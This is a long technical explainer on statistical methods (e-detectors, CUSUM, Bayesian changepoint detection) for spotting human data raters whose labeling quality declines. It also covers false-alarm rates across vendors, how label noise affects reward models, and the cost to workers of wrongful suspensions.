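An e-detector is a running measure of evidence for a change, M, that is never negative. While nothing has changed, the average value of M when someone stops watching is at most the average number of checks made by then, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. If the company raises an alarm when M reaches 8,400, M is at least 8,400 at every alarm, so the average number of checks before a false alarm is also at least 8,400. The proof needs no simulation and no assumption about the shape of the data.

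For gold questions, an e-detector can use the same evidence as CUSUM. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1 if the probability of failure is exactly 10%, and below 1 if the probability is lower. The evidence therefore does not grow on average as long as the probability of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%. Within this limit, the rater can improve, the questions can vary in difficulty, and one answer can affect the next.

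The two main versions update M as follows:

CUSUM version: new M = multiplier × max(old M, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts version: new M = multiplier × (old M + 1)

The CUSUM version is the ordinary chart on a different scale, so a value of 8,400 corresponds to a total of ln(8,400) ≈ 9.04 on the ordinary chart. The ordinary chart needed a threshold of 6.89 for the same average run length. By the earlier approximation, the higher threshold increases the delay from 38 checks to about 52 after a fall to 70%. The guarantee therefore delays the signal by about 280 labels, or a few days of a busy rater's work. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the company can't calculate a more exact threshold, because it has the same guarantee and always signals at least as early as the CUSUM version.

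The guarantee doesn't cover the rater who has one bad week in four, because the probability of failing a check in those weeks is 25%, well above the limit, even though it averages 10%. The company could set the baseline at 75%, but a lasting fall to 70% would then look almost the same as an ordinary bad week. More realistically, if careful raters never fall below 85%, the company can use that as the baseline, although the CUSUM version would then take about 112 checks to detect a fall to 70%. The fewer assumptions the company makes about normal behaviour, the larger or longer a real change has to be before it can be detected.

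E-detectors are more flexible about the size of the fall. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a company can run one tuned to 80% and one tuned to 70% and raise an alarm when their average reaches 8,400. At worst, one of them has to reach twice that value alone, which adds about five checks to the delay for a fall to 70% and about sixteen for a fall to 80%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same approach for changes of unknown size, where the number of detectors depends on how far apart normal and changed behaviour are.

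Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on the point difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. Their only assumption about the distribution of scores was that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. They defined normal performance as losing by an average of at least one point, and a real improvement as winning by an average of more than one. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons, the method signalled in early 2015, during the first season after LeBron James returned. One example with a known explanation is weak evidence of how well a detector works in general, but it does show that the method can run on real data whose average and spread vary from season to season.

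A company can get a stricter guarantee, a limit on the probability that a careful rater ever triggers a false alarm, by giving each possible starting point a smaller initial weight so that the weights add up to at most one. Detection then takes longer as the rater's record grows. With one simple choice of weights and a limit of 5%, a fall to 70% after 5,000 checks would take well over 100 more checks to detect, during which a careless rater would produce more than 2,000 labels. That is probably too many unless a false accusation would do serious harm.

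## Bayesian change-point methods

A manager can see from a CUSUM total of 5 that a rater is fairly close to the alarm threshold, but not how likely it is that the rater has become careless. Bayesian methods calculate that probability but, unlike a CUSUM chart, they require the rate at which raters change.

### One change at an unknown time

The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the simplest version in the early 1960s. It assumes that a rater changes at most once, and that a rater who hasn't changed yet has the same small chance ρ of doing so at each check. After every answer, the company updates the odds that the change has happened (its probability divided by the probability that it hasn't):

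odds(t) = (odds(t − 1) + ρ) × likelihood ratio / (1 − ρ)

Adding ρ and dividing by 1 − ρ accounts for the possibility that the change happened just before this check. The CUSUM weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, this ratio is 3 for a wrong answer and 7/9 for a right one.

Suppose ρ is 1/2,000, so that a rater who answers fifty gold questions a week changes after forty weeks on average. If the company is certain at first that the rater is careful, a run of wrong answers has this effect:

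| Wrong answers in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a change | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 15% | 35% | 62% |

If correct answers follow, the probability drops to 56% after the first, 32% after five, 12% after ten and about 1% after twenty. The rule assumes that a careless rater never recovers, so correct answers count as evidence that the change never happened.

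During a long run of right answers, the probability that the rater has changed settles at about 0.18% rather than zero, because a change may have happened very recently. Seven wrong answers in a row then raise it to 85%, compared with 62% if it had started at zero.

The result also depends on ρ. A ρ of 1/2,000 means about 10% of raters become careless each month, five times the working estimate of 2%. At 2%, ρ is roughly 1/10,000, and seven wrong answers starting from zero give only a 25% probability of a change.

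### When the new pass rate is unknown

Shiryaev's rule requires known pass rates before and after the change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method that requires neither rate and allows any number of changes. Fearnhead and Liu derived the method independently in the same year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

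The method tracks the run length, which is the number of checks since the last change. After 100 checks, the run length could be anything from 0 to 100, and the method keeps a probability for each possibility, along with the passes and failures in that run. For pass-or-fail checks, the natural starting point is a beta prior, a distribution over pass rates that works like a few imaginary earlier results. With a imaginary passes and b imaginary failures, the predicted chance of a pass is

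(a + passes in the run) / (a + b + checks in the run)

If a and b are both 1, every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start of a run. Each new answer then requires four steps:

1. For every possible run length, use the formula to calculate the probability of the answer that the rater gave.
2. Multiply the probability of that run length by the result.
3. Move a share 1 − H of each product to a run that is one check longer, and put the remaining shares together in a new run of length zero. H is the assumed chance of a change at each check.
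4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and add the answer to the counts of every continuing run.

Suppose a rater has passed 90 of 100 checks, the company treats these as a single run, and H is 1/2,000. The probability of failing the next check is 11/102, or 10.8%, if the run continues and 50% if a new run begins. Suppose the rater then fails five checks in a row. The probability of that sequence is about 0.00003 if the existing run continued throughout and 1/6 if a new run began just before the first failure. The probability that a new run began at any of the five checks is 76%.

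Shiryaev's rule, when it starts from zero, gives only a 15% probability of a change after the same five failures. It allows only for a fall in the pass rate to 70%, and five failures in a row would be unlikely even then. The run-length method also allows for pass rates close to zero, which explain the failures much better.

The order is reversed for a more typical careless rater, who fails 6 of the next 20 checks. Under Shiryaev's rule, these results are about 22 times as likely if a change occurred just before those checks as if no change occurred. Under the run-length method, they are only 2.6 times as likely. Most of the difference arises because the run-length method is not given the new pass rate, and the rest because it estimates the old one from only 100 checks.

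A narrower prior could recover some of that evidence, but Adams and MacKay draw every run's pass rate from the same prior, so that prior has to cover both careful and careless raters.

The method also treats an improvement as a change. To detect only falls in quality, the company can average over all the run lengths to get the probability that the current pass rate is below, say, 80%. The probability that the run length is zero isn't useful here, because with a constant H it equals H after every check, whatever the rater answers.

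The exact calculation gets slower as the record grows, because each check adds another possible run length. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) examines how much storage the calculation takes. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their combined probability is below about 1 in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per update roughly constant. The slowdown hardly matters for gold questions, since a rater who answers fifty a week has only 2,600 possible run lengths after a year.

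Adams and MacKay tested the method on magnetic measurements from a drilled well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. They plotted the results and compared some of the detected changes with known events, such as the start of the 1973 oil embargo. The plots look convincing, but they don't measure false alarms or detection delay, and none of the data are human labels.

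### If the assumed rate is wrong

Few companies know, even to within a factor of ten, how often their raters change. The table repeats the example of five failures after 90 passes in 100 checks, using three assumed rates of rater change.

| Assumed chance of a change at each check | Probability of a change after five failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 97% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 24% |

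With a wrong rate, the probabilities are therefore unreliable, though the alarms are less affected. Suppose a company uses Shiryaev's rule and raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches 81%. If it assumes a rate of 1 in 20,000 when the true rate is 1 in 2,000, it needs ten times as much evidence for an alarm, which takes about 15 more checks, or 300 labels, after a fall to 70%. Assuming too high a rate is probably worse. At 1 in 200, false alarms are about ten times as common, so a careful rater might trigger one every four months instead of every three years.

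### Accuracy that wanders

Other models let a rater's accuracy change slightly after every item instead of abruptly. In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) track these changes with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the rater's current accuracy, moves each guess slightly at random, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest answer. They do this without gold questions and use the estimates to decide which raters to ask next.

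A model in which a rater's accuracy wanders over time needs an assumption about how fast it wanders. In the simplest version, which assumes normally distributed errors, the best estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average, so choosing the average's weight implicitly sets the assumed speed. A weight of 5% on the latest result suits a careful rater whose true pass rate typically moves by about 11 percentage points over fifty checks. If it moves by only 4 points, the weight should be about 2%.

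Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, estimate the pattern separately for each worker:

x(t) = c + φ × x(t − 1) + random noise

A logistic curve converts x into the probability of a correct answer. When φ is close to 1, periods of high or low accuracy last a long time, and when it is negative, right and wrong answers tend to alternate. As long as φ is between −1 and 1, x keeps returning to a long-run level of c / (1 − φ), so the model suits a worker whose accuracy dips temporarily better than one whose accuracy has dropped permanently.

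A hidden Markov model can also be used, with the rater moving in either direction between two hidden states, attentive and inattentive. Shiryaev's rule is the special case in which nobody returns to the attentive state. If inattentive spells last twenty checks on average, the seven wrong answers in the first example raise the probability of inattention to 55%, rather than 62% under Shiryaev's rule. Ten right answers then reduce it to 5% rather than 12%. The hidden Markov model is better for short lapses, but a company that wants to find lasting declines has to check how long the inattentive state persists.

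In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen (2016) tested how well Markov models, autoregressive models like the one above and general machine-learning methods predict changes in work quality when workers receive extra payments. They recommend random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, because these were consistently accurate and worked well with limited data.

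Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, assume that an ordinary worker's attention rises to a peak and then falls, while that of experts and spammers hardly changes. When their model combines several people's answers, it gives more weight to labels from a worker's attentive period. Mou and colleagues assume no fixed pattern. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, to estimate from an expert's recent results whether to trust that expert with the next case.

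The evidence for these models varies a great deal:

| Work | Data used in the test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Donmez and colleagues | Simulated annotators | Better labels than a majority vote of all annotators |
| Jung and colleagues | Real judgments from 63 crowd workers | 79% of labels correct, against 71% using past accuracy |
| Yin and Chen | Real work in three Mechanical Turk datasets | Better predictions than models that ignored the payments |
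| Tu and colleagues | Labels changed to follow an assumed attention curve | 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in the accuracy of combined labels |
| Mou and colleagues | Simulated experts, some following real workers' accuracy curves | Better decisions than a system that ignored time |

Tu and colleagues' result is the weakest evidence about real raters. They generated changes in attention from a curve and then tested a model that assumes the same kind of curve. On the original labels, they compared other methods only with a version of the model that holds attention constant. The gain therefore shows that the model can use such a pattern when it exists, but not that workers follow one.

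Jung and colleagues used real judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search, with an average of 163 per worker. They trained the model on each worker's first ten results and then predicted the rest one at a time. For most workers, the model beat predictions based on their average accuracy so far, but that average is a weak baseline because it responds more slowly to change as the record grows. A moving average would have been a fairer one. The 79% and 71% figures also exclude cases in which each method was unsure, so they don't cover exactly the same labels.

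The researchers in that test also knew the correct answer to every item, which a vendor would not. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) studied what happens when few answers are known. With data from 49 workers in the same collection, they compared using a limited number of gold questions all at the start with using a few at the start and spreading the rest over the worker's record. With fewer than 25 gold questions, spreading them out tended to give better predictions. The case for spreading them out is even stronger for a monitor, because questions used up in the first week cannot reveal a change in the tenth.

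### What a probability adds to a CUSUM chart

Shiryaev's rule and CUSUM are closely related. If ρ is small, dividing Shiryaev's odds by ρ gives almost exactly the running total of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. That total covers every possible starting point, but one of them often supplies much of the evidence. The total therefore tends to rise and fall with the CUSUM total. The seven wrong answers from the first example raise a CUSUM total from zero to 7.7, past the alarm threshold of 6.89.

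Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM also have similar detection delays. Suppose both charts are set to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, with thresholds that give the same average run length. By a standard approximation, Shiryaev–Roberts takes about three checks longer than CUSUM if the change is present from the first check, but is about half a check faster if the change comes after a long period of careful labeling. These differences amount to ten to sixty labels, which is too small to decide which chart to use.

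The probability of a change implied by a given Shiryaev–Roberts total depends on ρ. A total of 8,400 corresponds to odds of 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81%, when ρ is 1/2,000, but to a probability of only 46% when ρ is 1/10,000. Changes are rarer in the second case, so a false alarm is a more likely explanation for the same evidence.

The probability of a change can be weighed directly against costs. If an expert audit costs $300 and catching a careless rater now would save $1,500 worth of labels, the audit is worth paying for once that probability exceeds 20%, though waiting for a few more checks may be better still. Shiryaev accounted for the option to wait and proved that, under his assumptions, raising an alarm when the probability first reaches a fixed level minimizes the chance of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for every check of delay.

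The company can also change ρ when it learns something new. Suppose it cuts pay and expects one rater in ten to stop trying immediately. If a rater with a long run of right answers then fails the next four checks, the probability of a change is about 90%. In an ordinary week, it would be about 17% after the same four failures. But if the company overestimates the effect of the pay cut, it will suspect many careful raters on very little evidence.

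After an alarm, the run-length method also estimates how far back the bad labels go. In the example of five failures in a row, if there was a change, the probability that it came just before the first failure is about 87%. With a fall to 70%, the estimate would be much less precise, and the company might have to recheck several hundred labels. A CUSUM chart gives a cruder estimate, which is the last time its total was zero.

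### How detectors did on Mozilla's data

Real records rarely fit the assumptions behind any of these methods. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) compared 25 detectors on software performance measurements. Eleven engineers marked the changes in 174 series, but the data themselves are machine measurements, not human judgments.

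The table gives some of the results. Precision is the share of a detector's reported changes that match one reported by an engineer, recall is the share of the engineers' reported changes that the detector found, and F1 combines the two into one score. Every detector except Mozilla's own method and the baseline uses the settings that gave it the best average score on these series.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
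|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's existing method | 99% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Run-length method | 73% | 68% | 0.67 |
| EWMA | 100% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Reporting no changes at all | 100% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Shewhart | 41% | 41% | 0.32 |
| CUSUM | 37% | 33% | 0.31 |

A detector that reports no changes scores 0.41, because Besbes and colleagues counted the first point of every series as a change that every detector finds. Shewhart and CUSUM charts scored lower. The run-length method was easily the best of the detectors that process measurements as they arrive, and it scored 0.63 even with default settings.

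The scoring puts CUSUM at a disadvantage, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. A reported change counted as correct only if it was within five data points of one that an engineer had marked, and a CUSUM alarm usually comes later than that. Under Mozilla's scoring, an alarm with the typical delay of 38 gold questions after a fall to 70% would count as both a false alarm and a missed change. The run-length method can assign a change to an earlier point, and Mozilla's own method waits for twelve measurements after a suspected change before deciding. The score doesn't penalize either method for the wait, so it measures how accurately a detector dates a change more than how soon it raises an alarm.

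The comparison still offers two warnings for a company that monitors raters. First, the scores depend heavily on the settings. Choosing the best settings separately for each series would have raised the run-length method's score from 0.67 to 0.80 and CUSUM's from 0.31 to 0.52, but a company cannot do that before it knows where the changes are. Even the scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because Besbes and colleagues chose the settings on the same series they used for scoring.

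The other warning is that experts often disagree about what counts as a change. Of the 5,781 changes that the engineers marked, 22% had no other engineer's agreement. A company that tests its monitor on old rater records would probably have the same problem, since nobody knows exactly when a rater stopped trying. It can avoid relying on such judgments by taking the records of careful raters, replacing half of the answers after a chosen date with coin flips, and measuring how long each detector takes to respond. The changes would be artificial, but the company would know when they happened, and the earlier part of each record would still contain a real person's good and bad weeks.

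Combining detectors helped only in some cases. Besbes and colleagues combined four methods that analyse a whole series at once, and requiring at least three to agree gave an F1 score of 0.78, better than any of the four alone. A similar vote among four detectors that work as the data arrive scored only 0.49, well below the run-length method by itself, because the other three were much weaker. A vendor would therefore gain little from adding poor detectors to a good one, but it could use a live detector to raise the alarm and a slower analysis of the full record to decide which labels to discard.

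## Base rates and false alarms across many raters and vendors

If a chart wrongly flags a careful rater once in 8,400 gold questions, a manager with one rater will rarely see a false alarm. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 raters who each produce 2,000 labels a month, about half the workload in the earlier examples, and each answers 100 gold questions a month. Together they answer 100,000 gold questions, and the charts produce about 12 false alarms a month.

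### Twelve false alarms a month

Whether 12 is too many depends on how many real alarms come with them. The predictive value is the share of alarms that mark a real change:

predictive value = real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms)

If 1% of raters change in a month and the charts catch all ten, 10 of the 22 alarms are correct, a predictive value of 45%. The predictive value falls to 8% (1/13) if only 0.1% change and rises to 81% (50/62) if 5% change. At the working estimate of 2% a month, it is 63%, so more than a third of the alarms would be about raters who had not changed.

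Raising the threshold greatly reduces false alarms. The table uses the CUSUM approximations for a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 70%, with the same assumption as before that the charts eventually detect every changed rater.

| Average run length | False alarms a month | Average delay | Predictive value if 0.1% change | If 1% change | If 5% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,400 checks | 12 | 38 checks | 8% | 45% | 81% |
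| 84,000 checks | 1.2 | 53 checks | 45% | 89% | 98% |
| 840,000 checks | 0.12 | 68 checks | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 15 checks to the delay, or 300 labels per changed rater. If ten raters change in a month, the first cut lets through 3,000 more labels from careless raters, about half of them random guesses, out of the two million the vendor produces. In return, the company wrongly flags about eleven fewer people. That is a good trade for most companies, but smaller falls add more delay. The same chart would take about 80 checks longer to detect a fall to 80%, which is more than three weeks of work.

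Raising the threshold reduces false alarms less when a rater's baseline is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 raters have a baseline of 90% but a true pass rate of 85%. If each triggers one false alarm per 580 checks, together they add about nine a month to the 11 from everyone else. The threshold that cuts other raters' false alarms tenfold cuts theirs only about threefold. Most of the remaining false alarms would then come from these 50 raters, and a manager who kept seeing their names might take that as proof of carelessness.

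### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A company may care less about the number of false alarms than about their share of all alarms. The false discovery rate is the average of this share. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that fixing the average run length for each rater doesn't control this rate. A fixed run length controls only the expected number of false alarms, and 12 false alarms could be most of the alarms in a month with few real problems but a small share in a month with many.

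No chart with a finite average run length can keep the false discovery rate low in every situation. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove this in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* with the case where no rater ever changes. The charts will still raise an alarm eventually, and if the company acts at that moment, 100% of its alarms are false. A higher threshold only delays this. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore allow the error to grow with the length of monitoring, and they call the ratio of error to monitoring length "error over patience".

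Their method gives each rater an e-detector with its own running measure of evidence, M. Suppose the company wants at most 10% of the raters on its list to be there wrongly, on average, if it acts after 100 checks per rater. With 1,000 raters, it flags the largest group of N raters in which everyone has

M ≥ 1,000,000 / N

The more raters look suspicious, the less evidence the company needs against each one. The last column gives the average number of checks the CUSUM version of the e-detector needs to reach that much evidence after a fall to 70%.

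| Raters flagged together | M required for each | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 83 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 68 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 64 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 58 |

The proof is short. Each wrongly flagged rater in a group of N adds 1/N to the false share. Since that rater's M is at least 1,000,000/N, this is at most M/1,000,000. An unchanged rater's M averages at most 100 after 100 checks, so each of the 1,000 raters adds at most 0.0001 on average, and together they add at most 10% on average. To extend the guarantee from a month to a year, the company must multiply every requirement by 12, and reaching the higher requirements takes about 16 more checks.

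The raters' results do not have to be independent, which matters because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a few vendors employ much of the workforce, and their raters share policies, tools and schedules. But each e-detector still has to be valid. If a gold question has the wrong official answer, most careful raters will fail it, and the evidence against all of them will rise at once.

The Bayesian approach is simpler. If the company flags a rater only when the probability of a change is at least 90%, then on average at most 10% of its alarms are false. With a base rate of 2% a month, the chance of a change at each check is 1 in 5,000, and a probability of 90% requires a Shiryaev–Roberts total of 45,000. That is close to the 50,000 the e-detector rule requires when it flags twenty raters. Unlike the e-detector rule, which adjusts to the number of raters who look suspicious, the Bayesian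 rule relies on an assumed base rate. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, Bayesian methods did well when the changes followed the assumed pattern, but a company new to monitoring can't be sure they will.

*Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) presents a method that controls the share of changed streams among those still active, which is closer to what a buyer of labels wants. If twenty raters become careless each month and detection takes 38 checks, or 0.38 months, about eight of the 1,000 active raters are careless at any time. However, the method permanently switches off every stream it flags. If a company removed raters this way, with an average run length of 8,400 checks, a careful rater would have a 13% chance of losing the job within a year.

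### Testing again before acting

Companies can avoid most wrongful sanctions by treating an alarm as a reason to collect more evidence. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a paper on hospital births, advises starting every investigation by checking that the data are accurate. For raters, this means looking for gold questions with wrong official answers. If the data are sound, the company can give the rater more gold questions.

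Suppose the charts have an average run length of 8,400 and twenty raters become careless in a month. There are 32 alarms, of which 12 are false. The company gives each flagged rater 50 new gold questions over the next 200 labels and acts only if the rater gets ten or more wrong. A careful rater gets that many wrong 2.5% of the time, and a rater who is careless on half the items does so 96% of the time.

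| | Careless raters | Careful raters | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| After the extra questions | 19.2 | 0.3 | 98% |

The extra test adds 1,600 gold questions a month to the 100,000 already in use. Even if only 0.1% of raters change, it raises the predictive value of an alarm from 8% to 77%. A single chart with an equally low rate of false alarms would need about 62 checks, or 1,250 labels, to detect the change. With the extra test, the company detects it after about 960 labels, 760 before the first alarm and 200 during the test.

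The company should not count the failures that triggered the alarm towards the second result, because the charts select raters who have just had bad results, and some of those results were bad luck. At 100 labels a day, the test's new questions take only two days, so the test might confirm a bad week instead of a lasting decline. Spreading the questions over two weeks makes that less likely. Meanwhile, the company can set aside the rater's new labels without stopping the rater's work or pay.

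A vendor can also continually shift gold questions towards suspicious raters. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for a monitor that can check only one stream at a time. The monitor keeps checking a stream until its CUSUM total returns to zero or reaches the threshold, then moves on to the next. When there are far more streams than checks, raising the totals of the unchecked streams slightly at each step can help ensure that the monitor doesn't ignore any of them for long. A vendor could similarly move some gold questions away from raters whose totals are near zero, as long as every rater still gets a few.

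### One chart for a whole vendor

A pooled chart combines the gold-question results of all of a vendor's raters. Suppose a vendor has 200 raters who together answer 20,000 gold questions a month. If one rater's pass rate falls from 90% to 70%, the vendor's pass rate drops by 0.1 points. Chance alone moves the monthly figure by about 0.2 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

The pooled chart is far better at detecting a small slip by everyone. If all 200 raters start flipping a coin on a tenth of their items, the pass rate falls to 86%. A pooled CUSUM chart tuned to that fall detects it in about 1,100 checks, or slightly more than a day, even with a threshold that allows only one false alarm in ten years. An individual chart tuned to 70% would take about 800 checks, or eight months of one rater's work. The 200 individual charts would eventually produce about 25 alarms a month instead of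 the usual two, and each alarm would seem to indicate one careless rater. A burst of alarms at one vendor is therefore a reason to look for a shared cause before contacting anyone.

Halme and Koivunen compared detectors in simulations with 100 data streams. Methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one stream changed, but they lost this advantage as more streams changed, and another method became more competitive. One solution is to run a detector of each kind. For cases in between, such as twenty careless raters out of 200, the company can add up the individual CUSUM totals and raise an alarm when the sum is high. This works even if the raters change at different times. Such an alarm can come sooner than one that identifies the raters, because it takes less evidence to show that some raters have changed than to show which ones.

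The pooled chart's precision depends on the vendor's raters staying much the same. Suppose careful raters' pass rates have a standard deviation of five points, and the busiest fifth do 90% of the work, as in the Visual Genome project. The vendor's pass rate then depends mainly on forty people. If a different forty were busiest each month, the rate would vary by about 0.7 points, more than three times as much as from chance alone. A monthly chart with limits based only on chance would raise a false alarm about one month in five. The company can instead set the limits from the vendor's past variation or compare only raters who worked in both months.

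Comparisons between vendors need similar care. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* explains that a fair comparison of hospitals must account for differences in patient numbers and risk. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that patient mix affects the number of false alarms. A company that sends easy questions to one vendor and hard ones to another should therefore not assume that the same threshold gives both the same average run length.

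Turnover can also hide changes. Suppose ten of the 200 raters become careless each month, and a careful newcomer replaces each of them a month later. About ten raters are careless at any time, so the pass rate stays at 89%. The pooled chart stays flat, although 120 people have become careless over the year. Turnover seems to be high in this work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, reports a survey of 160 US data workers. Respondents had worked for their current employer for a median of one year.

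### What the vendor shows the buyer

Vendors often check labels before the buyer sees them. In the project behind *Safe RLHF* (2023), the vendor's quality team reviewed each batch before passing it to the researchers. According to *Quality Assured* (2024), which compares ways of buying image labels, clients typically cannot see the work as it was before this check. For that study, a software company had to add automatic exports to make the earlier versions available.

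This review improves the labels but makes a change in the raters harder to detect. If the vendor's reviewers correct half of all errors, the buyer sees a pass rate of 95% from careful raters and 85% once those raters become careless on half their items. Each check then gives 0.07 nats of evidence, compared with 0.154 without review, so detection takes about twice as long. The pass rate could also fall from 95% to 90% because the reviewers stopped correcting errors, even if the raters hadn't changed.

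A vendor could hide even more by sending the buyer's gold questions to its best raters or leaving bad raters out of the record. A buyer therefore needs the original labels, a stable identifier for each rater, and the results of all checks, including checks on raters who have since left. Checking the vendor's reviewers also helps. For *SAM 3* (2025), an image-recognition model, the researchers inspected the work of the vendor's quality team and its annotators, and met the vendor every week to go through common mistakes.

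Quality can fail across a whole project. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about a Scale AI program meant to provide experts to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents called "spam", including gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text. It isn't clear whether the work got worse or was poor from the start. If it was poor from the start, a chart comparing the project with its own early months would not have revealed the problem, so a buyer also needs a fixed minimum standard.

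### What missed changes cost

Reward models can tolerate many bad labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, close to its score without added noise. The score fell to 0.757 with half the labels random and to 0.532 with all of them random.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and loser in a share of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. Swapping 10% reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But accuracy was an incomplete measure of the damage, because the average gap between the scores of winning and losing answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A model trained with 50% of the labels swapped was no better than random at choosing the best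 of several answers.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the original labels in that dataset are noisy, though some of these may reflect honest disagreement. Swapping a label that is already wrong corrects it, so the same number of swaps might do more harm to a cleaner dataset.

A few careless raters swap far too few labels to reach these levels. A coin flip reverses a careful person's choice half the time, so someone who is careless on half the items has a quarter of their labels swapped. With eight such raters among 1,000, about 0.2% of all labels are swapped. Raising the average run length from 8,400 to 84,000 increases that to about 0.27%. Suppose the company did no monitoring for a year, 2% of the remaining careful raters became careless each month, and nobody left. Only about 5% of the labels would be swapped by the end. At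 this base rate, the main reason to catch individual raters quickly is to avoid paying for useless work.

There are two exceptions. If a pay cut makes every rater careless on half the items, a quarter of the new labels are swapped, which is within the range where the score gap halved in Wu's experiment. Errors also do more harm on close pairs. Wu's model kept most of its signal when Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the largest score gaps, but lost nearly all of it when Wu swapped the 30% with the smallest. Raters who hurry make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so they may do more damage than the coin-flip model suggests.

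### What false alarms cost

False alarms can distort the data as well as harm the people wrongly flagged. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for detecting spammers from their labels alone, using two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other contained survey answers from 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers.

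On the survey data, none of the methods classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody, because at every threshold they removed at least as many genuine workers as spammers. On the safety ratings, removing only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people gave the best results. Removing more moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%.

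Most spammers in these datasets gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Methods that assume spammers answer at random can therefore miss spammers and remove people with unusual opinions. *NUTMEG* (2025) reports simulations in which standard models could make a group with consistently different views look like poor annotators. Its method, which allows groups to have different correct answers, estimated annotators' competence about equally well in the majority and the minority.

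A chart that compares raters with their own past is safer than these filters. A rater whose tastes have always produced an 80% pass rate will not trigger an alarm unless something changes. But if the company uses the vendor's average of 90% as the baseline, the points-based CUSUM chart will flag this rater after about 138 checks, or six weeks. The 50 extra gold questions offer little protection, because a careful rater with a true pass rate of 80% fails ten or more of them 56% of the time. Repeated pairs are a better second test for raters with unusual but stable tastes.

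Data workers' accounts suggest that many companies don't take this much care. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe automated systems that flag workers for missing targets and may suspend them until they pass another test. In their survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. The survey was shared through social media and worker networks, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. It also can't show how many suspensions were mistakes.

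One worker in the report lost access to the platform for three months, supposedly for breaking its guidelines, and support sent only what looked like an automated reply. A manager who knew the worker eventually arranged their return. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension and nobody had reviewed it. Reports from other countries describe similar secrecy. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that opaque algorithms largely manage Kenyan data labelers. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes interviews with 137 European data workers. Algorithms assign their tasks and sometimes set the pay.

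Some targets may also be unrealistic. A worker at GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to be 97% accurate, although the instructions did not cover many of the answers they had to judge. If careful raters pass 90% of gold questions, a careful rater who answers 100 a month would reach 97% in fewer than one month in a hundred.

The survey's typical respondent worked 29 hours a week at $15 an hour, earning $435 a week. If a company suspends every flagged rater without pay for two weeks, 12 false alarms a month cost careful raters about $10,400 in wages. If it first gives flagged raters the 50 extra gold questions while they keep working, the expected loss falls to about $260.

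## Monitors used on people: crowdsourcing platforms, exam marking and medicine

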